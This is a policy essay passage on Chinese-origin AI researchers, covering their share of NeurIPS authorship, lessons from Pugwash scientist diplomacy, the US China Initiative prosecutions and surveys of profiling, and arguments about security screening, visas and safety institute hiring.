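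In 2019, Chinese-origin researchers were already the largest group at NeurIPS, with 29% of authors, but only 11% of authors worked at Chinese institutions. Counting by origin would therefore have overstated China's share of the research by a factor of more than two and a half. By 2025 that factor had fallen to about 1.4, because more of these researchers were staying in China.

Chinese-origin researchers in America could still matter to China because they might return. Ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample moved to China, and one of them founded Moonshot AI. But most have stayed in America, and those who return are then counted among researchers working in China.

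The number of Chinese-origin researchers in leading AI publications is only indirect evidence of China's capability, since conference papers don't show who can train a frontier model. Tests of Chinese models are more direct evidence. If these tests show that Chinese developers could undermine a limit that binds all other developers, other countries need Beijing's cooperation whether or not China has earned a say.

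### Do shared backgrounds make agreement easier?

Researchers who speak the same language or have written papers together may settle technical questions more easily, and their governments may then find it easier to agree. American and Chinese researchers have many such connections. Metz and Tan report that researchers from these two countries have worked together on AI research more often since 2018 than those from any other pair of countries.

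Bucknall and colleagues note that AI became a topic at a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents only in 2023. By then, researchers in the two countries had been publishing together for years. Their joint papers may have helped to bring the discussion about, but they clearly weren't enough on their own.

The best evidence that scientists can help comes from the Cold War, when the scientists had much less in common. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. The first meeting was held in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, and the Pugwash Conferences have continued since. Their members come from rival countries but speak as individuals.

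At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists developed a way to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Each country would accept sealed "black boxes" that would record ground tremors, so that the other could check for explosions from a distance. British Pugwash (2025) credits this meeting and the discussions that followed with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

That influence was at most indirect. The two governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty didn't ban underground tests, the main kind the boxes would have detected. Public pressure also mattered, because by 1963 people had worried for years about radioactive fallout from tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel argues in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

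Pugwash probably had more effect on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Such defences can speed up an arms race, because if one side can shoot down half of the other's missiles, the other can double its arsenal to restore the threat. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the meetings probably changed some participants' minds and that Soviet scientists then influenced policymakers, but accepts that nobody can be certain. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) also credits Pugwash with "useful background roles" in five treaties.

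Soviet scientists also influenced policy through their own institutions. After Ronald Reagan announced his plan for missile defences in space in 1983, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists that contacted colleagues in America. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes studies in which the committee advised Moscow not to copy the American plan and to develop cheaper countermeasures. They could influence Moscow because they held senior positions there, and a Russian émigré at an American university would have had much less chance of doing so.

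China's experience with Pugwash was less encouraging. Senior Communist Party officials helped choose the Chinese participants between 1957 and 1964, shaped their message and set their aims, according to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*. One aim was to win over sympathetic foreign scientists. American policy may also have been an obstacle. The historian Carola Sachse cites a 1960 news report in which Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for the first meeting, claimed that the State Department wouldn't let Chinese physicists attend.

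Such contacts can still be useful despite Party control, because a scientist briefed by officials can say what Beijing might accept, which Li can't. But foreigners shouldn't mistake the official line for a private opinion.

People with experience of both countries may be the most useful. The historian Zuoyue Wang studied American-educated Chinese scientists, both those who returned to China and those who stayed in the United States, as a network in nuclear arms control. Andrew Yao, who takes part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has a similar background. He earned his doctorates in the United States and taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. A count of researchers with first degrees from China would leave him out, because his is from Taiwan. Western participants such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton aren't of Chinese origin, but they agreed on red lines with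 Chinese colleagues.

Origin would matter more in a forum where researchers represented their profession. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for open meetings between AI researchers and arms control experts, and cites a proposal that leading AI conferences help build agreement on policy. If NeurIPS authors elected delegates, for example, Chinese-origin researchers would be at least half the voters. The delegates still wouldn't represent the Chinese government, and NeurIPS's dispute over American sanctions suggests a conference would struggle to stay neutral.

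### The China Initiative

Origin is also a poor guide to a researcher's citizenship or loyalty. Yao became an American citizen and later gave up that citizenship to become a Chinese citizen. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing may have given up Chinese citizenship to become an American.

The best-known dispute over this kind of inference concerns the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. Many of its university cases turned out to be about paperwork, particularly whether scientists had disclosed their Chinese connections when applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen.

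Several prosecutions failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. The university closed his laboratory and his research group broke up, but prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. Anming Hu was acquitted because prosecutors couldn't show that he had misled NASA, as Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

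Some prosecutions under the China Initiative succeeded. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* describes some convictions as clear cases of economic espionage and others as relatively minor administrative offences. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who isn't of Chinese origin, was found guilty of lying to the FBI about his links with China and of failing to report income from a Chinese university. An undisclosed payment, as in his case, is better evidence of a problem than a person's birthplace.

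The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative in February 2022. In a speech that month, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the head of the department's national security work said that real security concerns had driven the cases (Olsen, 2022). But he accepted that grouping them under the initiative's name had encouraged a belief that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He said that prosecutors would in future consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether any false statement was material, and whether it affected national or economic security.

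### How scientists responded

Before the initiative ended, the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, worked with the University of Arizona to survey 1,949 scientists at top American universities. *New Research Reveals Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021) reports that 42.2% of the scientists of Chinese descent felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with 8.6% of the others. It also reports that 50.7% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the government was watching them, compared with 11.7% of the others.

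Li and Lee (2022), in *US–China Geopolitical Tensions*, report that 46% of the sample identified as Chinese, which isn't the same as having a first degree from China. Feeling profiled doesn't prove profiling occurred, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Lee also disclosed an outside interest in the Committee of 100. These problems could explain part of the gap, but it is nearly fivefold, so they probably don't explain all of it.

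A later survey by Xie and colleagues found that 61% of 1,304 Chinese-origin academics had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake in a form. Xie and colleagues warn that their sample wasn't random and probably exaggerates the effect. Far fewer researchers leave than think about leaving. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100 AI researchers, 87 stayed.

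In the Committee of 100's survey, 39.7% of scientists of Chinese descent wanted the United States to be tougher on China over stolen intellectual property, compared with 74.8% of other scientists. Despite this difference, anyone who assumed that a particular scientist of Chinese descent opposed a tougher policy would often be wrong. Xie and colleagues found that 89% of their respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Some may have felt they had to say so, but the answer doesn't suggest general disloyalty.

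Someone can also resent American policy and still want to work in America. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, and Metz and Tan report that he left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

In September 2025, a US House committee voted 34 to 28 to tell the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies, but lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026. In June, *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quoted the lawyer Robert Fisher, who had seen a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to charges so far. According to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, another lawyer said that the authorities were relying more on civil cases, which attract less attention. Lawyers who defend these researchers are well placed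 to notice a change but can't say how large it is nationally.

Recent prosecutions have mostly involved biology. UDN, relaying reports in the journal Science, describes Chinese postdoctoral researchers whom the United States deported after convictions over materials such as a wheat fungus and wrongly labelled DNA samples. Plant scientists said the fungus was already widespread in the United States, while officials said strict enforcement protected American farming. AI researchers don't bring biological materials into the country for their work, but they may still worry about how the authorities would treat their own minor mistakes.

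### The case for screening

The Chinese government does try to obtain foreign technology and secrets, and Olsen's speech gave examples from semiconductor technology to seeds for making medicines. AI companies are obvious targets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer from China, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems.

Background checks on staff wouldn't have stopped the hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, because the hacker broke in from outside. Metz and Tan nonetheless mention the theft to show that fears about Chinese staff are reasonable.

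The strongest reason to consider a person's connections to China is that its government can pressure relatives. Olsen described a campaign to force Chinese nationals to return, in which agents threatened one man's daughter and brought his elderly father from China to warn him. A researcher in Seattle who is loyal to her employer might still give in if officials threatened her parents in Wuhan. A laboratory could reasonably ask about this before giving someone access to a model's parameters, and offer help if a threat came.

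Origin alone is far too broad a test of who poses a security risk. Suppose that 1,500 Chinese-origin AI researchers work in the United States and five of them are passing on secrets. Investigating the whole group would subject 1,495 innocent people to scrutiny and miss any agent of another origin. Recruiters for foreign governments look for people with access to sensitive information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* that the Justice Department seized websites allegedly linked to China in June 2026. The sites posed as consulting companies and offered paid research to current and former federal employees with national security expertise.

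It is more useful to check for undisclosed employers, unexplained payments and unusual file copying, and to apply the same checks to everyone with similar access. Some people will still need closer scrutiny because of their family's situation or their work for a foreign military.

### Visas and safety institutes

The talent figures do support a welcoming visa policy. Xie and colleagues report that Chinese students earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, or about 5,800, and that about 87% of such graduates have stayed in the United States. If that rate holds, about 5,000 of the 2020 graduates will stay.

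Restrictions have a drawback even when they keep out a few people who would have stolen something. In 2018 the United States cut the length of visas for Chinese students in some high-tech subjects from five years to one, according to Li and Lee. A student who gives up on California may do the same research in Beijing and add to China's capability. Admitting her is also a risk because she might return to China with what she has learned, but most researchers in her position have stayed.

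Safety institutes recruit from the same population. Chinese-origin researchers make up between a third and just over two-fifths of NeurIPS authors working in the United States, so an American institute that refused to hire them would lose much of the available expertise. Federal agencies generally hire only citizens, which already excludes some of these researchers, though no one seems to have counted how many.

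Chinese-origin researchers who qualify could be especially useful, because many can read Chinese technical papers and test a model's safeguards in Mandarin. An institute can still restrict its most sensitive tests to staff who need to see them and have passed the relevant checks, wherever they went to university.
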